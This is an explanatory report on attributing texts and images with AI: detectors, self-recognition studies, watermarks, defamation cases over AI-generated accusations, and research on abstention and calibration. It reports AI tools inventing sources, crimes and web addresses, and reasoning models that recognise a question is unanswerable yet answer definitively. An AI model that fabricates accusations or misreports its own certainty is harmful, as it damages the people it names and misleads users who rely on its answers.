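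Investigators can do better with a large collection of outputs. In *Zero-Shot Attribution for Large Language Models*, Canonne, Pote and Sarkar (2025) asked whether most of a set of code samples came from a particular model. Their tool, Anubis, generates fresh samples from the suspected model and groups the samples in both sets by the probability the model assigns to each. If the two sets fall into the groups in different proportions, or differ within a group, the code probably came from another source. Anubis was accurate with about 2,000 samples. It also needs the model's probabilities, which a user with one suspicious email and a chatbot does not have.

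Many users only want to know whether a person or an AI wrote a text. Ko and colleagues measured how often detectors scored a random AI text higher than a random human one. Detectors they trained on similar material did so at least 96% of the time, even with new topics and model versions. Fast-DetectGPT, a ready-made detector, did so 51% of the time, almost the same as chance. An assistant should not accuse a student or colleague of using AI just because a general-purpose detector flagged the text.

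### Asking a model whether it wrote something

People also paste a text into a chatbot and ask, "Did you write this?" The model normally cannot see its conversations with other users, so it can only guess from the style. The company that runs it may have logs that would answer the question.

*Know Thyself?* (2025) tested whether ten models could recognize their own writing. When asked if they had written a text, most of them rarely said "yes", even when they had. A program that always said "no" would have been right about 90% of the time, and most of the models did worse. When asked which of the ten had written a text, they were right about 10% of the time, the same as guessing. A chatbot's denial is therefore almost useless as evidence, because it would probably have denied writing the text even if it had written it.

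*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews one study in which models had some ability to recognise their own writing, and became very good at it with training. In another, models simply chose the text they judged best. A model that prefers its own writing could pass the first kind of test without recognising it.

*AwarenessBench* (2026) describes a test that could help separate these abilities. A model first sees one text it wrote and one a person wrote, labeled "Entity 1" and "Entity 2", and has to say which entity it is. It then has to match two new texts to the same two entities. A model might do well on the second task by comparing styles but fail the first because it cannot identify its own style.

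A model's claim that it wrote a text can also be unreliable. *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025) describes an experiment on a small Llama model. Researchers found a pattern of internal activity linked to the model's recognition of its own text. They could make the model claim or deny having written arbitrary texts by strengthening or weakening that pattern.

### Tracing news excerpts and photographs

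An assistant with web search can look for the original instead of judging by style. In March 2025, Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism tested how well eight AI search tools did this. It took excerpts from 200 news articles, ten from each of 20 publishers, and asked each tool for the article's headline, publisher, date and web address. It chose excerpts whose original appeared in the first three results of an ordinary Google search.

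The tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Perplexity got 37% wrong and Grok 3 got 94% wrong. ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles but expressed doubt in only 15 of its answers, and it never declined to answer. Microsoft's Copilot declined more often than it answered. Some tools cited a copy on another website instead of the original article, and others invented web addresses.

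The Tow Center also gave seven chatbots ten photographs of news events by photojournalists. None could reliably identify where a photograph came from. A chatbot can describe a picture and suggest a plausible place, but a street may look much the same in two different years. A reverse image search, which looks for earlier copies of the picture, is usually a better first step.

These tests are old by AI standards, and current assistants may do much better. In October 2025 the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC published a larger study, which used a different test. Journalists from 22 public broadcasters asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity questions about the news and checked about 3,000 answers. They found serious sourcing problems, such as missing or misleading attributions, in 31% of them.

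The Tow Center's test was easier than many real cases because a correct answer existed and was easy to find. To answer a question about an unsettled attribution, an assistant needs to find several sources that disagree and credit each claim to the right one. If it can't find the original, it should say so instead of naming the most likely publisher.

### Why a watermark proves more than its absence

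A company can make its model's output easier to identify by adding a watermark, a hidden pattern that a detector can find. In one method for text, a secret key splits the model's vocabulary in half before each word, and the model slightly favours one half. Readers do not notice, but anyone with the key can count how often the text uses the favoured words.

Ordinary text would use the favoured words about half the time, or roughly 100 times in 200 words. Fewer than one in ten million such texts would use 140 or more by chance. A short text is less conclusive, because ordinary text would use at least 14 favoured words out of 20, the same proportion, about 6% of the time.

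Failing to find a watermark is much weaker evidence than finding one. Ko and colleagues point out that watermarking works only if the company chooses to add a watermark. The writer may have used another company's model or rephrased the text enough to remove the pattern.

The likelihood ratio shows the difference. Suppose that 30% of AI-made pictures carry a watermark that a detector can find, and that the detector wrongly finds one in 1 of every 10,000 ordinary photographs. Someone thinks there is an even chance that a picture is AI-made:

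| Result | Probability if AI-made | Probability if not | Chance that the picture is AI-made |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermark found | 30% | 0.01% | 99.97% |
| No watermark found | 70% | 99.99% | 41% |

Finding the watermark makes it almost certain that the picture is AI-made, while not finding it lowers the chance only from 50% to 41%. These figures are invented, but the contrast will remain as long as many AI-made pictures have no detectable watermark and false alarms are rare.

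A camera or editing program can attach an origin record to a file, stating when and how it made the file, and sign the record with a secret key. Anyone can check who signed the record and whether the file has changed since. Many cameras do not add these records, and taking a screenshot or uploading the picture to a website can remove them, so a missing record is no reason to call a photograph fake.

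Even strong evidence of this kind settles only part of the question. A watermark in the anonymous letter would show that a particular company's model produced the wording, but not who asked for it. A watermark in a photograph might mean only that someone used AI to sharpen a genuine picture. A valid signature shows that a record came from a particular device or organisation, but the organisation could have entered the wrong photographer's name.

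None of this can settle who took *The Terror of War*. The photographer used film in 1972, so the picture would have no digital record whether Nick Út, Nguyễn Thành Nghệ or Huỳnh Công Phúc took it, and its absence doesn't favor any of them. If AP signed a scan today and named Út in the record, this would show only that AP credits Út, which is already known. A watermark in an online copy would show that someone had put that copy through an AI tool, but would not cast doubt on the original.

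An assistant could therefore write:

> I can't tell from the image itself who took this photograph. Its lack of a digital origin record isn't evidence either way, because the picture dates from 1972. AP credits Nick Út, while World Press Photo has suspended its credit to him because it found the evidence inconclusive. Many websites still name Út, but most are repeating AP's credit without having investigated it.

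### What the results mean for each approach

An assistant has little reason to name the most likely author when it has only a short text. Stating its confidence may not help readers judge the answer, because in Lee's study stated confidence was mostly no higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Naming the most likely source works better when the assistant is identifying an AI model from a detected watermark, as long as it makes clear that it is naming a tool and not the person who used it.

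Asking a model for probabilities does not make it better at identifying writers. In another part of the experiment, Lee had the models divide 100% among the three students for each answer. DeepSeek V4 gave the true writer 25% on average, less than the 33% it would have given by splitting the total equally. Claude Fable 5 ranked the true writer first 99% of the time but gave that person only 59% on average. A developer could correct for Claude's underconfidence after testing it on many texts, but rescaling DeepSeek's numbers would not make it pick the right writer. The probability a model gives to "someone else" also needs testing, because several of the models were poor at noticing that the true writer was missing from the candidates.

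An assistant that weighs the evidence without giving a verdict can avoid some of these errors by sticking to features the user can check. For example, it can point out that two texts share an unusual misspelling. It should not say that the letter "sounds like an older man", since the models in Lee's study were often wrong about that. It should also ask who the writer was addressing in each text.

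An assistant that reports only what others have concluded does not need to judge style, but it does need to find and credit sources correctly. The Tow Center's results show that models can do this very badly, though in the quotation tests some models made few mistakes when given the right source. This approach should not lead an assistant to omit names when an attribution gives credit. Even if it refuses to guess who wrote an anonymous complaint, it should still say who wrote a published poem.

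## What defamation law does with false and hedged accusations

When an assistant names the wrong author or hacker, the person it names may sue the company that runs it. Defamation law gives people and companies a remedy for false statements that damage their reputations. A hedge such as "probably" or "is suspected of" changes what a statement means, and therefore what each side has to prove, but it is not a general defence. American, English and German courts apply different rules, but in all three countries a hedge protects a speaker best when the speaker also gives the evidence accurately.

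### What the person who sues has to prove

Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, lists five things a defamation claimant has to show in Delaware: a defamatory statement, its publication to a third party, a reference to the claimant, the third party's understanding that the statement is defamatory, and injury. One reader other than the claimant is generally enough for publication, so an answer in a private chat can count.

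A wrong attribution is defamatory only if it would make people think worse of someone. If an assistant wrongly tells the staff that the former colleague wrote the letter about fraud, some of them may admire the colleague for it. The claim is more likely to be defamatory if the letter is malicious, or if it quotes a confidential spreadsheet that its author must have leaked. Crediting *The Terror of War* to the wrong photographer does not harm that photographer, but it could defame Nick Út if it implied that he had knowingly taken another man's credit for fifty years.

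American claimants must also prove fault. Since *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), public officials have had to prove "actual malice" with clear and convincing evidence, and the Supreme Court later extended the rule to other public figures, such as celebrities and prominent activists. Actual malice means that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was; it does not require ill will. Private people usually have to prove only negligence, a failure to take reasonable care.

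| | United States | England | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who has to prove whether a damaging factual claim is true | Usually the claimant, who must prove it false | The publisher | Usually the publisher |
| Fault | Negligence for private people, actual malice for public figures | Not required, but a publisher has a defence if it reasonably believed that publication was in the public interest | Not required for an order to stop |

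A court can't question a model about what it believed, so an American claimant has to show what people at the company knew. Adams explains that the claimant must trace actual malice to the individuals responsible for the publication. That is hard when no employee saw the answer before the user did.

### Whether "probably" protects the speaker

The leading American case on hedges is *Milkovich v. Lorain Journal* (1990). Michael Milkovich coached an Ohio school wrestling team, and one of its matches ended in a brawl. After he testified about it, a newspaper columnist wrote that anyone who had been at the match knew in his heart that Milkovich had lied. The lower courts treated the column as opinion and therefore protected speech.

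The Supreme Court disagreed. It reasoned that "In my opinion Jones is a liar" implies that the speaker knows facts that show Jones lied, and can do as much damage as "Jones is a liar". The test is whether the statement asserts or implies something that could be proved false in court. The accusation that Milkovich lied under oath meets that test, and so does an accusation that a named person wrote a letter or broke into a computer. Adding "I think" or "probably" doesn't change that.

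American courts allow some open guesswork. In *Haynes v. Alfred A. Knopf* (1993), a federal appeals court said that a statement is not actionable if the speaker is plainly offering a theory or conjecture and does not claim to have verifiable facts. Speakers also have more protection when they set out the true facts behind a conclusion, because readers can then judge it for themselves. The longer answer about the Polish attack, which said who had examined what and where they disagreed, would therefore be much easier to defend than a bare "It was probably Static Tundra".

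A percentage is harder to classify. The assistant's estimate of a 70% chance that the colleague leaked the spreadsheet may be sensible even if the colleague is innocent. But readers will also infer that the assistant has evidence pointing to the colleague, which may be false. If the assistant had only two shared phrases and no measured error rate, a court could reasonably treat the 70% as it treated the columnist's opinion.

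English courts ask how much guilt the words imply. In *Chase v. News Group Newspapers* (2002), a children's nurse sued the *Sun* for reporting that police were investigating her over the deaths of 18 children. The Court of Appeal described three levels of meaning, which English lawyers still use:

| Level | Meaning | Example | What the publisher must prove to defend it as true |
|---|---|---|---|
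| 1 | The person is guilty | "Your colleague leaked the spreadsheet" | The colleague leaked it |
| 2 | There are reasonable grounds to suspect the person | "Your colleague is suspected of leaking it" | Reasonable grounds for suspicion existed |
| 3 | There are grounds to investigate | "The company should check whether your colleague leaked it" | Grounds for an investigation existed |

The levels are a guide, and a court can find a meaning between two of them. "Your colleague probably leaked it" would fall between the first and the second. The publisher has less to prove when the meaning is less serious, but an assistant with a one-page letter and a few emails might struggle to prove even a Level 2 meaning.

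The *Sun* lost because it could point only to someone else's allegations, and the grounds for suspicion normally have to lie in what the claimant did. This follows from the repetition rule, which treats whoever repeats an accusation as having made it. American law has a similar rule. An assistant that only reports what others have concluded is therefore not automatically safe, because "a security company says that this man did it" can be as defamatory as "this man did it". Exceptions include fair reports of court proceedings and, in England, accurate and impartial accounts of a dispute on a matter of public interest. The second exception might cover a balanced summary of who blames whom for a cyberattack.

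German courts first decide whether a statement is a claim of fact or an opinion. In a case about Google, LG München I (2026), one of Munich's regional courts, noted that a conclusion counts in principle as an opinion if the average reader can recognise it as conjecture. An accusation hedged with "probably" may therefore count as an opinion, but the court still weighs it against the damage to the person's reputation, and the speaker is likely to lose if it rests on untrue facts.

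German journalists who report an unproven suspicion must also have a minimum of supporting evidence and a matter of serious public interest, avoid presenting the suspect as guilty, and normally ask the suspect for a response first. An assistant can meet the first three conditions if it chooses its cases and words carefully, but it can't ask the suspect for a response before it answers. It could look for a published denial, but there won't be one if nobody has accused the person yet.

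### A hacking accusation that reached court

In January 2017 BuzzFeed News published a dossier on Donald Trump and Russia by Christopher Steele, a former British intelligence officer. Its last memo reported that XBT and Webzilla, companies owned by the technology entrepreneur Aleksej Gubarev, had used botnets (networks of hijacked computers) to attack the Democratic Party's leadership, and that Gubarev himself was involved. BuzzFeed warned that the dossier's allegations were unverified. Gubarev denied the accusation and sued BuzzFeed in Florida and Steele's company, Orbis, in London.

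Gubarev lost both cases, and neither court decided whether the accusation was true. In December 2018 the Florida judge ruled that BuzzFeed had a privilege to report on official action, because the FBI was looking into the dossier and officials had briefed the president on it. In October 2020 the London judge found the memo defamatory, but ruled that Gubarev had not shown that Steele and Orbis were legally responsible for BuzzFeed publishing it.

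An expert hired by BuzzFeed found signs that Russian hackers had used the companies' networks, but no evidence that Gubarev or his executives had taken part. Gubarev may therefore have been in the same position as Karen in Lin's example. A writer who treats the owner of a misused server as the attacker accuses the owner of a crime.

BuzzFeed won the Florida case because of the official interest in the dossier, not because it had called the dossier "unverified". For an assistant, a link to a court filing or a government statement is therefore better legal protection than a warning that a claim may be wrong, provided that the answer reports the document accurately. But Gubarev was left without a judgment that the accusation was false, although millions of people could read the claim that he had helped to hack a political party.

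### AI accusations in American courts

*Walters v. OpenAI* was an easy case for the company. A journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and it told him that the suit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights group. The suit had nothing to do with Walters. ChatGPT had earlier warned the journalist that it could not open his link, and he soon established that the claim was false.

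On 19 May 2025 a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI without a trial. According to Adams, the court found that a reasonable reader in those circumstances would not have been misled, and that the journalist had not in fact believed the claim. Walters also argued that OpenAI had acted with actual malice, because it marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that its answers are sometimes made up. The court found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false.

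The journalist could compare the summary with the real lawsuit, but staff who ask an assistant about the anonymous letter have nothing to check its answer against, and some of them already suspect the colleague. So a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes would protect OpenAI less in this situation than it did in Georgia.

Robby Starbuck, a filmmaker and activist, got further in *Starbuck v. Google*. He lists 22 statements that Google's AI tools produced between August and October 2025, including claims that he had sexually assaulted several women, taken part in the riot at the US Capitol and shot a man in the leg. He says that all the statements are false and that the tools invented sources for them. Google does not contend that the statements are true.

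On 24 July 2026 the Delaware court refused to dismiss the case, but it did not find that Google had defamed anyone. At this stage the court had to accept Starbuck's factual allegations and ask only whether it was possible, not probable, that he could win. Google had assumed, for its motion, that an AI's output can be defamatory, so the court did not decide that question and said it took no position on whether such claims are viable.

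Google objected to Starbuck's claim of publication because he had not said who received the statements. He had described two people who approached him after reading false claims, and the court held that he didn't have to name them yet. Delaware, unlike Georgia in the Walters case, does not require a claimant to show that the reader believed the statement.

Starbuck also bases his claim of publication on an alleged admission by Google's AI that it gave false information about him to 2,843,917 users. Google replied that he could not call the AI a habitual liar and then rely on its word. The judge let the figure stand for now because it was possible that the AI keeps such a count and had reported it correctly. Closer examination will probably discredit the figure, since a chatbot normally can't see its conversations with other people. The same goes for the AI's supposed admission that Google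 deliberately engineered it to damage people like him.

His better argument on actual malice is that he had warned Google. He complained publicly in 2023 and 2024 about false statements by Bard, a chatbot that later became part of Gemini, and Google's legal department received two letters from him before any of the 22 statements appeared. The court does not know exactly what the letters contained. But if the people responsible for the AI's answers knew that the answers included made-up crimes and did nothing, that could be evidence of actual malice. Nobody had warned OpenAI in this way about Walters.

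Google also argued that its disclaimers defeated the claim, because no reasonable person would rely on an answer that came with a warning. The court left this question for later because it had no evidence of what the warnings said, how prominent they were, or whether the people who read about Starbuck saw them. It added that Google had cited no case on how a disclaimer affects a claim of deliberate falsehood.

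Courts may come to treat a general disclaimer differently from a hedge about a specific claim. When "AI can make mistakes" appears under every answer, from recipes to accusations of rape, readers can't use it to judge which answers to doubt. A hedge such as "I found one anonymous post that says this, and no police or court record" lets them see exactly where the evidence is weak.

*Wolf River Electric v. Google*, a 2025 Minnesota case, may test how courts treat a little-known company. Wolf River, which installs solar panels, alleges that Google's AI Overview wrongly said the state's attorney general was suing it over its sales practices. The attorney general had sued other solar companies. The parties first disputed whether a state or federal court should hear the case. Wolf River says customers cancelled contracts after searching for it. If it can prove that, it will have the readers and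 the financial loss that Walters lacked. As a private company, it might also have to prove only negligence.

### Whose statement is an AI overview?

In Germany, the main dispute has been whether a search company is responsible for what its AI writes. Search companies have limited liability for the pages they list. A German court cannot expect them to check the whole web, so they usually have to act only after someone points out an obvious violation.

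Two related publishing companies in Munich found that Google suggested the word "scam" when users typed the name of their online shop. One version of the AI Overview for that search began by confirming that the shop was known for dubious practices, and another by saying there were "indications" of scams. The overview linked the publishers to other firms accused of luring customers into unwanted subscriptions. The first source it cited was a law firm's article that did not mention the publishers. The publishers complained by letter and email, then through Google's online form. Eight days after the first complaint, the search still produced much the same text.

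On 28 May 2026 LG München I issued an injunction against Google, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation. It held that the AI overview was Google's own statement because the AI had answered the question in its own words, organised the material under its own headings, added advice on what to do and, above all, made claims that appeared on none of the linked pages. Google could have compared the text with its sources, a much smaller task than checking the web.

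Google argued that users know AI can be wrong and can follow the links. The court answered that a person who makes a statement is not normally excused because others could disprove it. It compared users to people who read only a newspaper's front page, and said the overview would lose much of its point if everyone had to check every link.

The court treated "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion but still banned it, because the claimed connection with the other firms was untrue. The ban also covers the weaker claim that there are indications of scams. The court gave an AI's "opinion" less weight than a person's, since it comes from an algorithm rather than anyone's conviction. If other courts adopt that reasoning, "I think" will protect a developer less than it would a journalist.

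Four days later, a Berlin court took a very different view of the same product. A perfume company had sued Google because Google's AI answers listed cheap imitations of the company's brands. LG Berlin II (2026) held that a reasonably attentive user sees an AI answer as a new format for search results. In the court's view, Google did not adopt the content as its own or control it, because the answer depended on what other people had published.

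The two courts disagree about how users see these answers, but they were deciding different questions. The perfume company could win its trademark claim only if Google had used the brand names in its own commercial communication. Someone suing over a false accusation doesn't have to show that. The law firm SKW Schwarz also notes that the texts in the Berlin case largely stayed within the search results, while the one in the Munich case went beyond them.

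An assistant that only reports what others have concluded could benefit from that difference, but should not rely on it too heavily. In Munich, Google also lost over claims that it may have drawn from customer reviews, such as that the publishers ignored written enquiries. Google had reworded the complaints as facts and could not show that they were true. Writing "Several reviewers say that the company ignored their letters" would have made a different claim.

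A company can benefit when a court reads an AI answer as a whole. PPC Land's *German court dismisses surgeons AI Overview lawsuit* reports that in September 2025 a Frankfurt court rejected an application by plastic surgeons over an AI overview about an operation, after finding the overview "ultimately not false" in context. The case concerned competition law, and the judges thought an objectively false overview could well be unlawful.

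Google said in June 2026 that it would appeal against the Munich ruling (Foo, 2026, *Google to challenge German ruling saying it is liable*). A court in Aachen has meanwhile followed that ruling. *Google haftet für den KI-Modus* (Pfitzer, 2026) describes the case of a doctor who had recently left his post as a professor at a university hospital. On 28 August 2026 a colleague told him what came up in a search for his name and the German word for suspension from work. Google's AI Mode, which writes longer answers than the overview, said that he had been suspended and had a criminal conviction, when both were true of another former professor.

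The doctor wrote to Google the same day, but Google did not act on that complaint or on a lawyer's letter. On 24 September the court banned the statements, noting that Google's own AI would have found the error if Google had given it the doctor's objections. This was an interim order, as in Munich, so neither court has held a full trial. But both courts put a lot of weight on what the company did after the complaint, as does Starbuck in the Delaware claim.

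### How the risk depends on the accused

Developers face the most legal risk when an assistant falsely accuses a named private person. In the United States, that person may need to prove only negligence, and in Europe they can also use data protection law. In March 2025, the privacy group noyb complained to Norway's regulator on behalf of Arve Hjalmar Holmen, after ChatGPT falsely said that he had murdered two of his sons. The answer also included correct details, such as his home town. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to keep personal data accurate, and noyb argued that a disclaimer doesn't satisfy that duty.

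Unlike most defamation claims, a complaint like Holmen's doesn't require proof that anyone else read the answer. It is less clear how the accuracy rule applies to an honest probability, since "There is a 9% chance that he wrote it" may be accurate as an estimate even if he did not write it.

Companies can also sue for defamation, but the rules are somewhat less favourable to them. The data protection regulation covers only natural persons. LG München I confirmed this and decided the publishers' case under other law. In England, a business must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss. The Vladivostok programming school might be able to show this if an assistant blamed it for the Polish attack and it lost pupils. Its claim would be much weaker if the assistant mentioned only the server.

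American and English courts do not let governments sue for defamation, because citizens must be free to criticise them, so "Russia's FSB probably did it" carries almost no legal risk there. Individual officials can still sue if a statement identifies them. Some other countries punish insults to the state, and a developer that operates in one of them may face legal risk under those laws.

A claimant has to show that readers would connect the statement with him or her, and a label such as Static Tundra refers to nobody in particular. In *Knuppfer v. London Express Newspaper* (1944), a Russian émigré in London sued over an article that accused his political group of collaborating with the Nazis. He led its British branch, which had only 24 members. The House of Lords ruled against him because the article was about the group and did not refer to him. Someone who felt defamed by an article about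 Static Tundra would also have to explain why people thought he belonged to it. The assistant loses this protection once it adds a name, an employer or a photograph.

### Lawful answers that an assistant should still avoid

A developer could avoid nearly every defamation lawsuit and still run an assistant that does a good deal of harm. Correctly naming a whistleblower is usually not defamation, because the statement is true. If an assistant calls a dead photographer a thief, his family normally cannot sue in England or most of the United States. An American senator would have great difficulty suing over a careless accusation of bribery, because carelessness is not actual malice. A former colleague who loses a job offer over an assistant's guess may not have the money for a lawyer, or may never learn what the assistant wrote.

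The opposite mistake is to refuse whenever someone might sue. This would benefit companies that have faced serious, well-documented allegations, because the assistant would never mention them. Google told the Munich court that liability would make AI in search impossible, but it offered no evidence, and the court asked only for a check of the text against the pages it came from.

Listing the evidence without giving a verdict may carry less risk in Germany. The Munich court also refused to ban the claim that the publishers sold subscriptions in a dubious way, because those words were not in the overview. Readers might have inferred the claim, but the court said it can prohibit an unstated claim only if it is factual and the text makes it practically unavoidable. The risk is greater in England, where the meaning of a text includes what an ordinary reader would infer from it. A list of five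 clues that all point to the former colleague can count as an accusation there, even without a verdict.

For a question like the one in Munich, an assistant could write:

> I found no evidence that this publisher runs a scam. A law firm has published a warning about subscription traps, but it concerns a different company, and I found nothing that connects the two. Some of the publisher's customers complain on review sites that they paid for subscriptions they did not receive. I can't check those complaints. If you have received an unexpected invoice, you can compare the sender's name and address with those on the publisher's website.

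The user learns about the complaints and how to deal with a suspicious invoice, and the publisher is not held responsible for another firm's conduct. While the case was under way, Google's overview changed to a similar answer, telling users not to confuse the shop with the dubious firm. The court still granted the injunction, because Google had not formally promised to stop and nobody could rule out the old answer coming back.

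## When to name and when to decline, and whether models can be trained to do it

Even when an assistant may lawfully name a suspect, it still has to decide whether the evidence is good enough. Suppose a correct name is worth *b*, a wrong one costs *c*, and declining is worth nothing either way. If the suspect is guilty with probability *p*, naming them is worth *pb* − (1 − *p*)*c* on average. This is above zero only if

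*p* > *c* ÷ (*b* + *c*)

If a wrong name costs as much as a correct one is worth, the assistant should name a suspect only when the probability is above 50%. If a false accusation costs nine times as much, the threshold is 90%. The costs in this table are only illustrative:

| Answer | Cost if wrong (a correct answer is worth 1) | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Telling a wind farm's operator which hacker group's methods to check for | 0.5 | 33% |
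| Telling someone who follows the news which state was behind an attack | 1 | 50% |
| Telling an editor which photographer to credit | 3 | 75% |
| Telling a customer that a small firm took part in an attack | 9 | 90% |

C. K. Chow analysed this trade-off in 1970 for pattern-recognition systems that could reject an unclear input instead of misclassifying it. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) apply the idea of penalising errors to language models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, and cite Chow's paper as a classic source for it.

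Adding "probably" to a name changes the threshold less than one might expect, because it makes a false accusation less harmful but also makes a correct one less useful. If it cuts the harm from 9 to 6 and the benefit from 1 to 0.8, the threshold falls only from 90% to 88%.

An assistant that doesn't name anyone can usually still set out the evidence. If that answer is worth *v*, the threshold for naming someone becomes (*c* + *v*) ÷ (*b* + *c*). If *b* and *c* are both 1 and *v* is 0.4, the threshold rises from 50% to 70%, because the user already gets something useful without a name. If the answer without a name would do harm, *v* is negative and the threshold falls. With the anonymous letter, listing the writing habits it shares with the former colleague's emails could amount to an accusation, in which case it is better to say nothing about the style.

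The probability also has to apply to the specific case. Suppose a model names the right group in 80 of 100 cases. In 60 of them investigators have published clear findings, and the model is right in 57. In the other 40 the evidence is thin, and it is right in 23. If the threshold for naming a group is 75%, a developer who relied on the 80% average would let the model name one every time, and 17 of its 40 answers in the hard cases would be false accusations. The model should name nobody in those cases, because its chance of being right is only about 58%.

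### Why models guess

On most tests of language models, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, so even a guess with a 1% chance of being right scores better on average than declining. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that this is a major reason models keep stating falsehoods with confidence, since developers work to improve their scores on these tests. They examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, may give it less credit than a fair answer that contains factual errors.

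The group's 2026 article compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The first three rows below are its results, and the last follows from them:

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Points per 100 questions if each wrong answer costs one point | −4.8 | −56.2 |

o4-mini ranks above GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, although it made almost four times as many errors. Kalai and colleagues then told both models that only correct answers would count and that they should guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini now got 21.8% right and o4-mini 20.2%, so GPT-5-mini's lower score before was due to declining more often rather than less knowledge.

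They propose stating the scoring rule in the question. The model is told to answer only if it is more than *t* confident. It gets one point for a correct answer and nothing for declining, and loses *t* ÷ (1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 for 75% and 9 for 90%. This is the same as the naming rule when a correct answer is worth 1 point. But people who ask who hacked a company rarely say how sure they want the assistant to be, so the developer has to choose a threshold for them.

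Some tests do reward declining. In one question from a benchmark about social bias, people see a Christian and a Muslim flee a bombing, and the model has to say who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell. This is an attribution question with two suspects and no useful evidence, but a model could learn to decline it by recognising a question about prejudice, which would not help it decline when the suspects are two hacker groups.

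Guessing also has a cause that comes before the tests. Before developers train a model to answer questions, it learns to predict text, and it can't predict a fact that follows no pattern and has hardly appeared in its training data. Kalai and colleagues prove, for a simplified setting, that if 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, the model at this stage should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. Facts about little-known people are the most likely to appear once or never. A model that answers from memory is therefore likely to be least reliable about the people with the least chance to correct it. Web search helps, but when a search finds nothing, the usual scoring still rewards a guess.

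### Too sure on hard questions, too unsure on easy ones

The threshold rule works only if a model's confidence is roughly right. Michael and colleagues, whose May 2026 study found 11 models overconfident on average, also built LifeEval, a test whose difficulty they could control exactly. They told a model a person's sex and current age, then asked it to guess the person's age at death and state the chance that its guess was within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. They calculated the real chance from US life tables.

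When a guess had to be within one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but they were right 9.6% of the time. When it had to be within 20 years, their average confidence was 80.5% and they were right 92.0% of the time. Their confidence rose when the task was easier, but by far less than their accuracy did.

If the same pattern holds for attribution, a model will name suspects too readily when the evidence is unclear and decline too readily when it is clear. Questions that the evidence cannot settle are hard, so overconfidence is the bigger danger for them. With a 90% threshold, a model that gives 90% confidence but is right only 70% of the time loses an average of two points per name (0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 9).

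These models date from 2024 and 2025. The ones that reason step by step before answering did much better on LifeEval, where their stated confidence had a correlation of 0.94 with the real chance, compared with 0.48 for the others. Newer models may do better still, though LifeEval is an unusually tidy task because the life tables contain all the information needed to answer.

Models can also give well-calibrated estimates in cybersecurity if they have good comparisons. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) asked panels of five simulated experts, all played by the same model, to estimate how often an AI agent had succeeded on a hacking test, given other agents' results. For GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1, the calibration error was between 1.6 and 4.1 percentage points. Without the names and descriptions of the agents and tests, the estimates became useless, and on two of the three tests they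 tended to move in the opposite direction from the actual success rates. An analyst with an unidentified intruder is closer to this situation, so good calibration on well-documented groups is weak evidence that a model will be calibrated about an unknown one.

### Recognising a question that has no answer

In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on more than 35,000 questions that the models should not have answered definitively. In one example, a vet has prescribed 5 mg of a drug per kilogram of a dog's weight, and the owner asks how much to give without stating the weight. A model could abstain without refusing outright, by asking for the weight or pointing out that it was missing.

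The models did best on questions whose answer nobody knows, and were nearly perfect on one set of these. They did much worse when the question or the accompanying material lacked a necessary detail. By analogy, a model may be better at saying that nobody knows who took *The Terror of War* than at recognizing that a one-page letter and a few emails are too little to identify a writer. Assistants probably face the second situation more often.

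Larger models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones. Two models with extra training in step-by-step reasoning abstained 24% less often, on average, than the versions without it, even on maths and science questions. They often invented the missing detail. Their written reasoning sometimes expressed doubt, but the final answer was definite. Similarly, *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally recognised that a problem was unsolvable, but their answers did not indicate this.

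Kirichenko and colleagues partly fixed this with a system prompt (standing instructions from the developer) that described when not to answer. The models then abstained more often when they should have, with little increase in unwarranted abstentions. This is encouraging because developers can easily change a system prompt, but the researchers doubt that doing so makes models any better at reasoning about uncertainty.

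### Do models act on their own doubts?

A model might report low confidence and still answer. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) told ten models that they would gain one point for a correct answer, lose between 0.1 and 100 points for a wrong one, and score zero for declining. With a penalty of 100, a model should answer only if its confidence is above 99%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, the models hardly declined more often as the penalty rose, although many of them stated confidence well below 99%.

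The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence was too low. GPT-5-mini's score, averaged over penalties of 10 and above and adjusted for penalty size, improved from −0.54 to −0.09. All ten models improved but still scored below zero, the score for declining every question. This filter can remove answers that a model gives despite low stated confidence, but it can't catch wrong answers whose stated confidence is too high.

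Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, found in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* that models act on their confidence. The researchers gave four models multiple-choice questions and told them to decline if their confidence was below a stated threshold. The models declined more often as the threshold rose. In one model, Gemma 3, the researchers also strengthened or weakened an internal pattern linked to confidence. The model declined 66.5% of questions with the strongest push towards doubt and 7.0% with the strongest push towards confidence.

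The two studies may not conflict, because they used different models, questions and instructions. Kumaran and colleagues gave the models a threshold, while Wang and colleagues gave a penalty, which the models had to convert into a threshold. A developer should probably state the threshold, but the exact wording matters too. The first version of the instruction had almost no effect on Gemma 3, and the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases to find a reliable one.

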